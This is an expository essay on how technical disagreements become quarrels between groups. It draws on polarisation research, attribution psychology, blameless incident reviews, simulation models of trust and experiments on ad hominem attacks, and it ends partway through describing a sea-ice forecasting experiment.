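# Heated rhetoric and group framing in technical disputes, and what blameless incident reviews offer

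## What turns a technical disagreement into a quarrel between groups

Engineers disagree about why a server failed, doctors about whether an infection has cleared, and economists about next year's inflation. These are technical disagreements, which are disputes about facts, causes, forecasts or methods that evidence or analysis could in principle help to settle. Many end when somebody runs the right test or people lose interest. In others, people begin to argue about who is careless, dishonest or paid to take a position, and after a while an outsider can guess what each of them will make of a new result just from knowing which side they are on. Philosophers of science, psychologists, political scientists and management researchers have all studied parts of this change, under different names. Software engineers encountered a related problem in their work, where the people who know most about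 a failure often have the most to lose by describing it. Companies such as Etsy and Google therefore adopted a way of reviewing failures without looking for someone to blame.

### One outage, argued three ways

Suppose an online shop has a platform team, which looks after the servers, and a payments team. At 14:02 the platform team rolls out a configuration change that shortens the time a server waits for a reply before giving up. At 14:09 the checkout page starts to fail, and the problem lasts forty minutes. Ines, on the payments team, thinks the change caused the outage. Tomas, on the platform team, suspects a memory leak in the software that payments released the evening before. This is a factual question, and they can investigate it by comparing the machines that received the change with those that didn't, or by replaying the afternoon's traffic on a test copy with the old setting restored.

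Tomas could reply to Ines that two of the failed machines never received the new configuration, so the change can't explain every failure. He could reply that anyone who had opened the logs would be too embarrassed to post such a theory. Or he could write, "Your team always does this. Something of yours breaks and you blame us."

The remark about the two machines criticises the claim and gives Ines something to check. The remark about embarrassment is heated rhetoric, meaning insult, ridicule, contempt or accusation during an argument. A blunt statement such as "this theory is wrong and the logs refute it" isn't heated rhetoric, because it criticises the theory. "Your team always does this" is us-versus-them framing, which presents the dispute as a contest between two camps, so that people judge a claim by who makes it.

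Heat and camps often arrive together, but either can turn up alone:

| | No camps | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | "Two of the failed machines never got the change." | "Platform has discussed this, and we stand by our change." |
| **Heated** | "Read the rollout list before you embarrass yourself. Two of those machines never got the change." | "Payments broke the shop and is lying about it, again." |

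The platform team's courteous statement may be the most tribal message of the day if the whole team signed it and nobody opened the logs, while the rude message about the rollout list contains the best evidence in the thread. Rudeness and tribalism can also outlast the disagreement. The two teams may come to accept that the memory leak caused the incident and still sneer at each other for a year. So a study that counts rude words will miss polite tribalism, and an experiment that varies only group labels can't show the effect of insults.

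"Your team always does this" is harder to dismiss than it looks, because it contains a factual claim. If the payments team had wrongly blamed the platform nine times out of ten, Tomas would be right to want more evidence the next time. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, call judgments about the reliability of other scientists' work essential to scientific practice. Tomas can reasonably use a track record to decide how much weight to give Ines's report, but it becomes a problem when he uses it as a reason not to look at the two machines at all.

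Camps also change who gets heard. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) discuss a perceived split between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" and warn against sorting, which presses many opinions into two exclusive packages. They argue that a field with less sorting has more "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is unexpected given where they stand. In the outage, that person would be a platform engineer who thinks payments has a point, but she has a reason to keep quiet once the argument is platform against payments.

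### Opposing beliefs and mutual dislike

"Polarisation" has at least two relevant meanings. In belief polarisation, subgroups hold stable opposing beliefs although they can see the same evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall use the word in roughly this way, and note that other authors use it more narrowly, such as for two people who each grow more confident in opposite views after reading identical evidence. In what psychologists call "group polarisation", like-minded people talk themselves into a stronger view than any of them began with.

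Polarisation differs from ordinary argument in that the disagreement is stable. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a paper on models of how beliefs spread, notes that groups also disagree on their way to consensus, and doesn't count this as polarisation. An example is a disagreement between Ines and Tomas on Tuesday that the replayed traffic settles on Wednesday. It would be polarisation if both teams had had the same logs for six months and each still taught its own version to new hires.

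Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between groups, and most research on it concerns American political parties. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the person's own. The average gap rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. It widened because people grew colder towards the other party, while their warmth towards their own did not rise.

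Groups can dislike each other strongly without disagreeing much, and reducing the dislike may leave the disagreement unchanged. Iyengar and colleagues report that dislike can increase in some settings while differences over policy shrink. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, similarly found that partisan bias and anger can grow without an equal increase in disagreement on the issues. In an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the "Outgroup-Agree" condition lowered affective polarisation by about 4.8 points, but the estimated change in attitude polarisation was 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is not distinguishable from zero. Another condition, "Ingroup-Disagree", lowered both.

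Dislike may still feed back into what people believe. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024), a study of contentious discussions on Twitter, describes hostility to the other side as leading people to take a position simply to oppose that side. If that happened in the outage, Tomas would defend the configuration change because the payments team had attacked it.

How much of this carries over from political parties to engineering teams is uncertain. Americans acquire a party young and seldom change it, while engineers may change teams at the next reorganisation. But Iyengar and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research in which even trivial distinctions between groups led people to feel warmly towards their own group and think poorly of the other. Two teams, or two schools of research, seem likely to show a milder version of this.

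### Conflict over the work and conflict between people

Management researchers make a related distinction between task conflict, which is disagreement about the work itself, and relationship conflict, which is friction between the people doing it. Technical disagreement is one kind of task conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) list "judgments and interpretation of facts" among their examples of task conflict, along with disputes over resources and procedures.

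For years many researchers hoped that task conflict would help teams by bringing out information that agreement would hide. Estimates of its correlation with team performance have varied. De Dreu and Weingart pooled 25 samples and found a correlation of −.23. In 2012, De Wit and colleagues pooled 95 samples and found almost no correlation (−.01). Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled 211 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* and found correlations of −.09 for task conflict and −.28 for relationship conflict.

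The average correlation between task conflict and performance is −.09, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation ranges from −.48 to +.30 in the middle 80 per cent of settings, so in some teams arguing about the work goes with better results. One factor that predicted a more negative correlation was how strongly task and relationship conflict tended to occur together in a sample. This fits the idea that disagreement does harm when it turns personal, but it falls well short of proving it, because these are correlations based on team members' own reports of conflict, and a team that is already failing has plenty of reasons to quarrel. "Performance" also covers grades, profits and creativity, and a team can do well on those and still be wrong about what caused an outage.

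Simons and Peterson (2000), in *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, give three possible explanations for why task conflict and relationship conflict get entangled. People may take an objection to their idea as an objection to themselves, as Ines might on reading about the two machines. Harsh tactics in an argument about the work may start a personal feud. Or two people who already dislike each other may mistake their dislike for a disagreement about the work. Better manners would help with harsh tactics, but would do little if two people were arguing about the configuration because they already disliked each other.

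Edmondson and Smith (2006), in *Too Hot To Handle*, used transcripts of management meetings to trace how a disagreement became personal. At a manufacturer they call Elite Systems, two executives argued over whether to keep investing in the firm's struggling high-end business. Adams thought the sales data plainly showed it was failing. McAlister accepted every figure but disagreed with that conclusion because the investments hadn't had time to pay off. Within minutes both were repeating themselves. Each then began to wonder privately whether the other was protecting his own interests, afraid to admit a mistake, or just stupid. Progress stopped, and Adams finally complained aloud that McAlister was trying to take decisions off the table.

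Those private questions are motive attribution, which means explaining an opponent's view by bad intent or self-interest instead of by the reasons the opponent gives. Edmondson and Smith trace it partly to naive realism, the belief that one sees the facts as they are and that any reasonable person would see them the same way. If Adams believes this and McAlister still disagrees after seeing the data, Adams will conclude that McAlister is unreasonable or has a hidden motive. This can happen without anyone raising their voice, so a transcript can look civil well after the participants have stopped listening to each other.

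Edmondson and Smith expect this with "hot" topics, which combine high stakes with clashing values or interests and with uncertainties that the available facts can't resolve. They think ordinary debate over the facts works well enough for "cool" topics, where the data are accessible and the goals are shared. The outage starts as a cool topic, but it would quickly become hot if somebody had overwritten the logs and the losing team stood to lose its budget. Edmondson and Smith closely observed dozens of teams, some of which they were also advising, so their account is better evidence for the order in which things go wrong than for how often they go wrong.

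### Character and circumstance

People attribute motives to others because of what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and to underrate their situation. They tend to explain their own behaviour more by their situation. Tomas thinks Ines posted her theory within ten minutes because she is the kind of person who blames others, while Ines would explain that her manager wanted a cause by half past two.

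In the classic demonstration, from 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Even when the students knew that an instructor had assigned the writer's position, they tended to think the writer believed it. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a later study of the effect, and that attempt, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, succeeded.

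Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* that the students' inference may have been sound. It would be an error only if the instruction fully determined what people wrote, and instructions don't do that. In a 1980 study, fewer than 70 per cent of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. Suppose half of a class supports Castro, and all the supporters but only seven in ten of the opponents would write a pro-Castro essay on request. Out of 100 students, 50 supporters and 35 opponents hand one in. The chance that any one of those 85 essays came from a supporter is 50/85, or about 59 per cent, so the essay is weak evidence of its author's view.

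Their model makes the reasoning general. The probability *a* that someone takes an action depends on the sum of a disposition *d* and a situational push *s*:

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *d*))

Their example is a museum with a donation jar. If 73 per cent of visitors would give unprompted, the average disposition is *d* = 1. If 92 per cent give when a guard is watching, the guard adds *s* = 1.5, for a total of 2.5. An observer who knows about the guard can allow for his effect, but one who never noticed him will attribute the whole 2.5 to the visitors and greatly overestimate their generosity, without making any error in reasoning.

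That last case matters most for disputes. Tomas can't see the message from Ines's manager, so he will read too much into her haste even if he weighs everything he knows correctly. To correct this, he needs to find out more about her afternoon. Edmondson and Smith report that almost nobody in their meetings considered that their own behaviour might be part of the pressure on the other person.

The same habit extends to groups. People tend to blame another group's failures on what its members are like and credit its successes to luck or circumstance, and do the reverse for their own group. Psychologists call this the ultimate attribution error. They also find that people take one member's conduct as typical of the whole group. Someone who says "Your team always does this" after one engineer's hasty post is doing both, by treating the post as typical of a dozen people and blaming it on their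 character. Tomas would explain the platform team's own outage last month by saying the team was short-staffed.

### Blame and accountability

Blame here means looking for the person at fault in order to punish or shame them. Accountability is the duty to explain what one did and help repair it, and it need not involve punishment. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, based his case for reviewing failures differently on this distinction. In Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, he argues that engineers who expect a reprimand will hold back the details that would explain the failure, which makes a repeat more likely. Engineers who can speak safely, he says, are still "on the hook" for making the system safer. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability".

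Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident's impact, its causes and the actions that should prevent a repeat. An incident here means a failure or near-failure serious enough for formal review. A postmortem is blameless when its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for the conditions that made the failure possible without blaming any person or team.

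A blameless postmortem is still specific about who did what. If the configuration change did bring down the checkout page, the postmortem records that Tomas rolled it out at 14:02, what he could see on his screen, and why the change looked safe. He then probably helps to write the check that would have caught it. Allspaw places the practice within a "just culture", an organisation's policy of protecting honest accounts of error while still responding to recklessness and malice. The assumption of good intentions is a deliberate correction for the attribution error. Because it covers teams as well as individuals, it rules out "your team always does this" as well as "you should have known better". The assumption may be false, however, and rival groups with money or reputation at stake will find it harder to accept than colleagues do.

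The case for bringing blameless reviews into technical disputes depends partly on whether heated rhetoric or group framing makes people use evidence worse, so that they discount a good result because of its source, stop looking, or keep what they know to themselves. It also depends on whether removing blame leads people to report more, learn more and repeat fewer failures. On this second point, Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures.

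## Models of how distrust between camps stops evidence from spreading

If Tomas refuses to look at one result from the payments team, the damage may be small. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study what happens when everyone in a community repeatedly ignores the other side's results. The simulated researchers, called agents, follow a few fixed rules. A modeller can start with honest, competent agents, add some distrust, and see what changes.

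### A community choosing between two drugs

O'Connor and Weatherall built their model on a framework that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998. It can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. Action A is the established drug, which everyone knows works half the time. Action B is a new drug that works slightly more than half the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below one half.

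Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better, a credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Every round then goes like this:

1. Each doctor prescribes A if her credence in B is below 0.5, and B otherwise.
2. She treats a fixed number of patients and counts the successes.
3. All the doctors see all the counts.
4. Each doctor revises her credence in B.

Everyone already knows how well A works, so only trials of B are informative. A doctor who prefers A learns nothing from her own patients, so only people who disagree with her can change her mind.

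When the doctors trust every count equally, they revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Every simulated community reaches consensus, usually on B. Occasionally a run of unlucky results convinces everyone that B is worse, and the mistake becomes permanent because nobody tests B again.

O'Connor and Weatherall then added distrust by having each doctor treat a colleague's count as less certain the further the colleague's credence lies from her own. They justify this with the example of Jill, who can't directly observe how reliable Ian is. She judges him by whether his past conclusions were right, and her best guide to that is what she already believes. If Ian's beliefs are far from hers, she supposes he is less reliable. She is wrong, because every agent in the model reports real results honestly.

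### How much a distrusted result counts

To update on a report she doesn't fully trust, Jill uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let H be the hypothesis that B is better and E the result that Ian reports. The subscript *i* marks her initial probabilities and *f* her final ones:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) · P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) · P_f(not E)

In words, she works out what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, then averages the two according to how likely she thinks it is that the result is real. That likelihood, P_f(E), comes from the trust formula:

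P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, *d* · *m*) · (1 − P_i(E))

Here *d* is the distance between Jill's credence and Ian's, and *m* sets how quickly distrust grows with distance. P_i(E) is the probability she gave such a result before Ian reported it. If she and Ian agree exactly, *d* is 0 and she treats his report as certain. Once *d* · *m* reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so his report doesn't change how probable she thinks the result is.

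The two formulas reduce to something simpler. As long as *dm* is no more than 1, the trust formula gives P_f(E) = (1 − *dm*) + *dm* · P_i(E), and therefore P_f(not E) = *dm* · P_i(not E). Putting both into Jeffrey's rule gives:

P_f(H) = (1 − *dm*) · P_i(H | E) + *dm* · [P_i(H | E) · P_i(E) + P_i(H | not E) · P_i(not E)]

The expression in square brackets is just Jill's old belief, P_i(H), divided into the case where E happens and the case where it doesn't. So:

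new belief = (1 − *dm*) × fully trusting belief + *dm* × old belief

Jill moves only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence supports. A separate formal theory, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), also derives underreaction to information from limited trust, at least in one class of cases.

Suppose Jill is at 0.40 and Ian, at 0.80, reports that B worked for 7 patients out of 10. Suppose also that B's true rate must be either 0.6 or 0.4. Seven successes are about five times as likely at the higher rate, so with full trust Jill would move to 0.77. The distance between them is 0.40, and what she actually does depends on *m*:

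| *m* | Share of the full update she makes | Jill's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.47 |
| 2.5 or more | 0% | 0.40 |

The difference between 0.62 and 0.47 matters because it changes which treatment Jill prescribes. At 0.62 she starts prescribing B and collects her own evidence, which she trusts completely, while at 0.47 she carries on with A and still depends on Ian for evidence about B.

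Ian trusts his own data, so he has moved from 0.80 to 0.95. At *m* = 2, the gap between him and Jill has grown from 0.40 to 0.48, even though both moved in the right direction. If Ian gets another 7 out of 10 in the next round, he rises to 0.99 and Jill only to 0.49. The gap is then just over 0.50, the distance at which *m* = 2 reduces his influence to nothing, so no further success of his will persuade Jill to try the drug, even though she is very close to doing so.

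A colleague with more moderate views could still shift Jill's belief. If that colleague, at 0.60, had reported the original 7 out of 10, Jill would have moved to 0.62 in one step, even with *m* = 2. This arithmetic underlies both "surprising validators" and O'Connor and Weatherall's suggestion that a neutral group review the evidence on Lyme disease, the medical dispute that motivates their model.

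### How often the simulated communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall tried communities of 2 to 20 agents, success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.8, 1 to 100 trials per agent in each round, and values of *m* from 0 to 3. They ran each combination a thousand times. Overall, 50 per cent of runs ended in polarisation, 40 per cent in consensus on the truth and 10 per cent in consensus on the wrong answer.

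Those percentages depend on which settings the modellers included, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. They also count a run as polarised if even one agent holds out against all the others, so a polarised community need not be evenly split. The trends are more informative. Greater distrust produced more polarisation and left more agents with the false belief. A larger advantage for B helped somewhat, but once trust was low enough, nearly every community polarised even when B was obviously better.

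Permanent polarisation is impossible at *m* = 1, because only agents at exactly opposite extremes would ignore each other completely. These communities reached consensus, but on average took two to three times as long as communities without distrust. In a real field, doctors could go on prescribing the worse drug for many more years.

Permanent polarisation requires some distance at which other people's evidence stops counting. O'Connor and Weatherall replaced their straight-line formula with several differently shaped curves and got similar results whenever the curve included such a cutoff. When even the most distant agents kept a little influence on each other, the split was not stable, although agreement could take so long that this hardly mattered in practice. If people behave at all like this, reading a rival's results with suspicion is very different from not reading them.

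Another variant removes the limit on *dm*, so that a sufficiently distrusted report pushes belief the other way. O'Connor and Weatherall call this anti-updating. It represents people who expect the other side to mislead them on purpose, which resembles motive attribution in an argument. With *m* = 3, Jill would respond to Ian's seven successes by treating the report as certainly false and dropping from 0.40 to about 0.35. In this version, the believers' credences rise above 0.99, while the doubters' sink below 0.01 instead of settling at a range of low values. Polarisation was slightly more common than when agents ignored each other, and more agents usually ended up wrong, because enthusiasts with distant beliefs could lower the credence of people whom moderates would otherwise have convinced.

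### When disagreement on one topic affects another

Real camps seldom differ on only one question. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* extends the model to agents who investigate two unrelated questions at once and decide whom to trust by looking at both. Each agent's two credences become coordinates on a square, and *d* is the straight-line distance between two agents:

*d* = √(difference on topic 1² + difference on topic 2²)

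In the earlier example with *m* = 1, Ian's result moved Jill from 0.40 to 0.62. If they also disagree about a treatment for an unrelated illness, with Jill at 0.10 and Ian at 0.90, the distance between them rises from 0.40 to 0.89. The same seven successes then move Jill only to 0.44, so the unrelated disagreement keeps her with A.

Over many rounds, agents end up listening to the same people on both topics, and their beliefs on the two come to match. Weatherall and O'Connor compared this with simulations in which agents decided whom to trust separately for each topic. Across the settings they tried, beliefs correlated more strongly when trust depended on both topics. At high levels of distrust the correlation fell again, but only because the agents had split into four camps, one for each combination of views. Adding a third topic gave the same result, though it was usually weaker.

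In another version, half the agents are certain of one answer to an old question, half are certain of the opposite, and none ever change their minds. All the agents then start on a new question with random beliefs. When they split over the new question, they tend to divide into the same two camps. Because the old belief never changes, it works like a fixed label, such as membership of a political party or the platform team, so this version is a fairly direct model of us-versus-them framing. The label has no bearing on the new question, and which camp ends up on which side varies by chance from run to run.

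Weatherall and O'Connor call this "how possibly" modelling. It shows that distrust can make unrelated beliefs correlate without a shared ideology or interests, but it doesn't show that any actual faction formed this way. A shared ideology would also produce correlated beliefs, so a correlation in a real field isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The result also depends on how the agents measure distance. With the formula above, disagreement on a second topic reduces trust, but even perfect agreement on it never increases trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead judge each other by the topic on which they are closest. Each additional topic would then be another chance to find common ground. For example, Ines and Tomas might trust each other's logs because they once fixed a different outage together.

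### Group labels that don't depend on belief

Other modellers have given agents explicit group identities, with less pessimistic results. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, Fazelpour and Steel divided agents into two equally competent groups. Each agent counted data from its own group in full and multiplied data from the other group by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The two options were very hard to tell apart, with success rates of 0.500 and 0.501. A community succeeded if every member favoured the better option after 3,000 rounds.

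When everyone could see everyone's results, communities with extreme distrust (*w* = 0.005) did worst. Communities with complete trust came second to last, behind even those that gave the other group's data only a fortieth of the normal weight.

Some distrust helped in well-connected communities because misleading results also spread quickly there. If a few early trials of B go badly and everyone believes them, everyone drops B. Some distrust keeps part of the community testing B until better evidence arrives. In sparser networks, such as a ring where each agent hears only from two neighbours, this benefit largely disappeared and strong distrust did serious harm. The benefit was smaller because misleading results already spread slowly in those networks.

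These findings are easier to reconcile with O'Connor and Weatherall's than they first appear. In Fazelpour and Steel's model, an outsider's evidence counts for something unless *w* is exactly zero, and each experiment had a thousand trials, so a great deal of evidence still got through. The factions model shows a similar, small benefit. With an old, fixed division, true beliefs became slightly more common as *m* rose from 0 to about 0.7, a range in which all agents still influenced each other somewhat. Above that, they declined steeply.

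Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, compared distrust of a different group with distrust of a different opinion. Under opinion-based trust, an agent weighted a neighbour's data by the share of past rounds in which the two had made the same choice. In sparse random networks of ten agents, 32 per cent of runs polarised with opinion-based trust, against 4 per cent when agents discounted the other group's data by 90 per cent. They think the likely reason is that an agent with only a few neighbours soon hears only confirmation if it stops listening to those who disagree.

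The results changed when Fazelpour and Rubin added pressure to conform, rewarding agents for making the same choice as their own group. They used networks of forty agents, who were eight times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group as to an outsider. Under mild pressure, 63 per cent of communities chose correctly with opinion-based trust, 60 per cent with full trust and 45 per cent with group-based trust. Fazelpour and Rubin also included the attribution error that Tomas made about Ines. Agents with opinion-based trust allowed for the pressure on themselves but took everyone else's choices as sincere.

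Distrust can also be one-sided. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, Wu (2022) simulated a dominant group that ignored or devalued what a marginalised group reported, and found that the marginalised group gained several advantages in learning the truth. In discussing Wu's work, Fazelpour and Rubin note that inquiry as a whole still suffered.

Whether group bias helps or hinders consensus depends on who talks to whom. In *Social identity bias and communication network clustering interact*, Steiglechner, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) modelled a hundred agents who influenced each other's opinions, with no evidence and no right answer. When links were random, 72 per cent of societies with in-group bias reached consensus, compared with 95 to 97 per cent of unbiased ones. When links were highly clustered, so that most of an agent's contacts also knew each other, 42 per cent of biased societies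 reached consensus, compared with 22 per cent of comparable unbiased ones. Group members were scattered across the network, so their loyalty to the group kept small local pockets of opinion from becoming isolated. These figures measure only consensus, and a society can agree on something false.

In these models, distrust between camps does the clearest damage when people ignore the other side completely, or when distrust grows with disagreement. It would be too strong to say that distrust always makes a community worse at finding the truth.

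### From distrust to heated rhetoric

No agent in any of these models insults another. In the trust models, an insult can affect the outcome only by making people discount evidence more steeply, through a higher *m* or a lower *w*. If Ian's ridicule raised Jill's *m* from 1 to 2, his seven successes would take her to 0.47 instead of 0.62, and she would never try the drug. The model shows the effect of a higher *m*, but it provides no evidence that ridicule raises *m*. Jill might ignore the ridicule, or bystanders might come to trust Ian less while their opinion of Jill stayed the same. Only experiments on people can show which happens.

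Ridicule could also do harm without reducing trust. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, simulated agents who believed all the evidence they received but also preferred to act like their neighbours. Without that preference, 96 per cent of communities on random networks reached consensus on the truth. At a fairly high level of conformity, all members took the better action in only 55 per cent. In networks of two close-knit cliques joined by one link, strong conformity produced lasting polarisation in a quarter to a half of runs. The agent linking a mistaken clique to the other one learned the truth but kept acting like the rest of its clique, so it never generated the evidence that would have persuaded them. If mockery makes it embarrassing for a platform engineer to test the payments team's theory, this model describes her situation better than a model of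 distrust does.

Communities can polarise even when everyone is trusting and independent-minded. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which agents agree about what the evidence is and how reliable it is, but start with different background beliefs, so the same result can push two of them in opposite directions. A review of the field, *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), reports a similar finding by Nielsen and Stewart for ideally rational agents. McAlister's dispute with Adams looked more like this at the start, since he accepted every sales figure but disagreed about what the figures meant. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, by contrast, Jill doubts whether the seven successes happened. Restoring trust in the data would therefore help her, but would not have helped McAlister.

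Two camps that have seen the same evidence may still disagree because of distrust, conformity or different starting assumptions, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which. None of the agents in these models lies, so the models also leave out the situation in which distrust is most useful. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, created by tobacco firms in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. They also cite a simulation by Holman and Bruner with one permanently biased agent. The simulated community did better when its members could learn to give that agent's evidence less weight.

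In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) argue that scientists who downgrade an equally qualified opponent's competence because of a disagreement should still reconsider their own view. They also think scientists can have good reason to hold firm while more evidence is on the way, because a field that agrees too quickly may settle on a mistake. Jill could do both by staying with A for now and continuing to count Ian's patients as evidence.

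O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that researchers could better decide when to be wary of a source by checking whether its data persistently differ from what most other sources find than by how far its beliefs are from their own. They admit this test is harder to apply. In the outage, Tomas would have to check the payments team's logs against other records before deciding how far to trust them.

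## Experiments on insults, attacks on motives and group labels

The simulated doctors distrusted one another because the modellers had written distrust into their rules. Psychologists have tested how real people behave by showing readers claims that discredit scientists, putting party symbols beside a factual question, and exposing doctors to rude remarks during a simulated emergency. Hardly any of the participants were experts arguing with rivals in their own field, so the results are only indirect evidence about technical disputes.

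### What attacks do to an audience

A manager who knows little about servers can't interpret the logs when she reads the thread about the outage, so she has to decide whom to believe. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested readers in roughly her position. The researchers wrote short scientific claims, such as one that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, and credited each to a named scientist. They invented the claims or chose obscure topics so that no reader would already have a firm opinion.

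Barnes and colleagues ran their experiment with 439 American college students and then with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. Each participant read twelve claims, six of which were followed by a sentence attacking the data, the scientist or both. Participants then rated every claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". They were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

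The table gives the average loss of support in points, with Cohen's *d* in brackets. Cohen's *d* is the change divided by the spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What the added sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
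| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The effects in the top four rows did not differ statistically from one another, and those in the bottom two were not distinguishable from zero. A financial interest therefore reduced support for a claim about as much as a serious flaw in the study behind it did.

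This could mean that readers give too much weight to motives, too little to methods, or both. A study of foot powder with no control group can't show that the powder prevents cancer. Someone trained in research would give it almost no weight, yet the average reader moved by about six-tenths of a point. Barnes and colleagues cite a survey by Wolters and others in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important than the source of funding. That is some reason to expect experts to react differently, although people can be wrong about what sways them.

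Barnes and colleagues had expected the accusation of fabricating this study's data to do the most damage, because it attacks both the person and the evidence. It did no more damage than the flaw alone. They suggest that one attack may remove most of the trust readers have to lose. That explanation fits poorly with the results, because the average rating moved by less than a point and could have fallen much further.

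They explain the weak effect of the attacks on competence with a theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, and propose that doubts about ability matter less. A simpler explanation is that readers may have been responding to the quality of the evidence for each accusation. The sentences about fabrication reported the findings of an official ethics investigation, while the sentence about sloppiness reported what unnamed colleagues felt.

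Some loss of support is justified. A consultant paid by the manufacturer may well design a study that favours the product, and the tobacco industry gave people good reason to discount research it had paid for. Barnes and colleagues say they measured what influences people, not what should influence them.

All six attacks were calm in tone. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, varied the tone and found that aggressive language made a speaker in a scientific debate seem less trustworthy and his information less credible. Some of the wording differed only slightly. For example, the aggressive version called an opponent's errors "really dumb methodological mistakes", and the neutral version left out "really dumb".

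The two experiments suggest that an open insult hurts the person who delivers it, while a calm remark about motives hurts its target. If Tomas wrote that anyone who had opened the logs would be too embarrassed to post Ines's theory, the manager might think less of Tomas. If he politely mentioned that Ines's bonus depends on payments having a clean record, the manager might think less of the theory, although she would have learned nothing about the servers. A rule against rude language would prohibit the insult but not the remark about the bonus. However, this comparison is between two studies that used different materials, and neither varied tone and motive together.

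In real disputes the critic may have a motive too. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 105 Australian students, 110 people of 22 nationalities and 105 Australian adults. The experiments used 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The articles varied in whether the critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that made weight-loss pills. Participants rated both their trust in the original scientist and their belief in the claim from 0 to 10.

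In every sample, belief in the claim was between 0.3 and 0.65 points lower when the critic was a specialist in the subject than when the critic came from another field (*d* from 0.14 to 0.32). The students believed the claim slightly more when its critic had something to gain (6.06) than when the critic did not (5.67). The other two groups showed no reliable difference based on the critic's vested interest.

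The adults in the last experiment rated a critic who had an interest as less trustworthy, at 3.96 against 4.95. But they didn't give the original claim back any of the support it might have lost to the criticism. If onlookers treat a dispute this way, a doubtful objection can keep weakening support for a claim after people have stopped trusting the person who raised it. Every article contained a critic, though, so the experiments can't show how much the criticism reduced support.

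Presentation probably explains much of the contrast with Barnes and colleagues, who found that a financial interest had a clear effect. They stated the interest in a sentence of its own, and it belonged to the person making the claim. Readers in the newer study had to infer it from the name of an employer, whereas in a heated argument somebody usually points it out. When the researchers checked, the last sample judged the critic's expertise correctly in about 14 of the 16 articles, but the critic's interest in only about 12.

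All these participants were bystanders, so the experiments did not measure whether Jill gives less weight to Ian's next result after he ridicules her, which in the model would be a rise in *m*. They do suggest that one attack can change several relationships at once, because an audience may come to trust the target less, the attacker less, or both. The experiments also measured opinions minutes after a single exposure, on topics the readers had no stake in. A specialist who has read the same accusation many times may have grown used to it or come to believe it.

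### Party symbols and a graph of sea ice

Unlike an attack, a group label gives readers no information about a particular person beyond which side that person is on. The label might still change how readers use evidence.

The best-known test used a graph of Arctic sea ice that many people misread. The ice has been shrinking for decades, but the last point on the graph was higher than the one before, so some readers concluded that the ice was growing. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) recruited 2,400 Americans online, half liberal and half conservative, and paid them for accuracy. Everyone looked at the graph, forecast the extent of the ice in 2025, and then had two chances to revise the forecast.

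Some revised alone. Others belonged to networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, and before each revision they saw the average forecast of four other members. The researchers set up these networks in three versions:

- In the anonymous version, participants saw only the average.
- In the logo version, they saw the average with the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant underneath.
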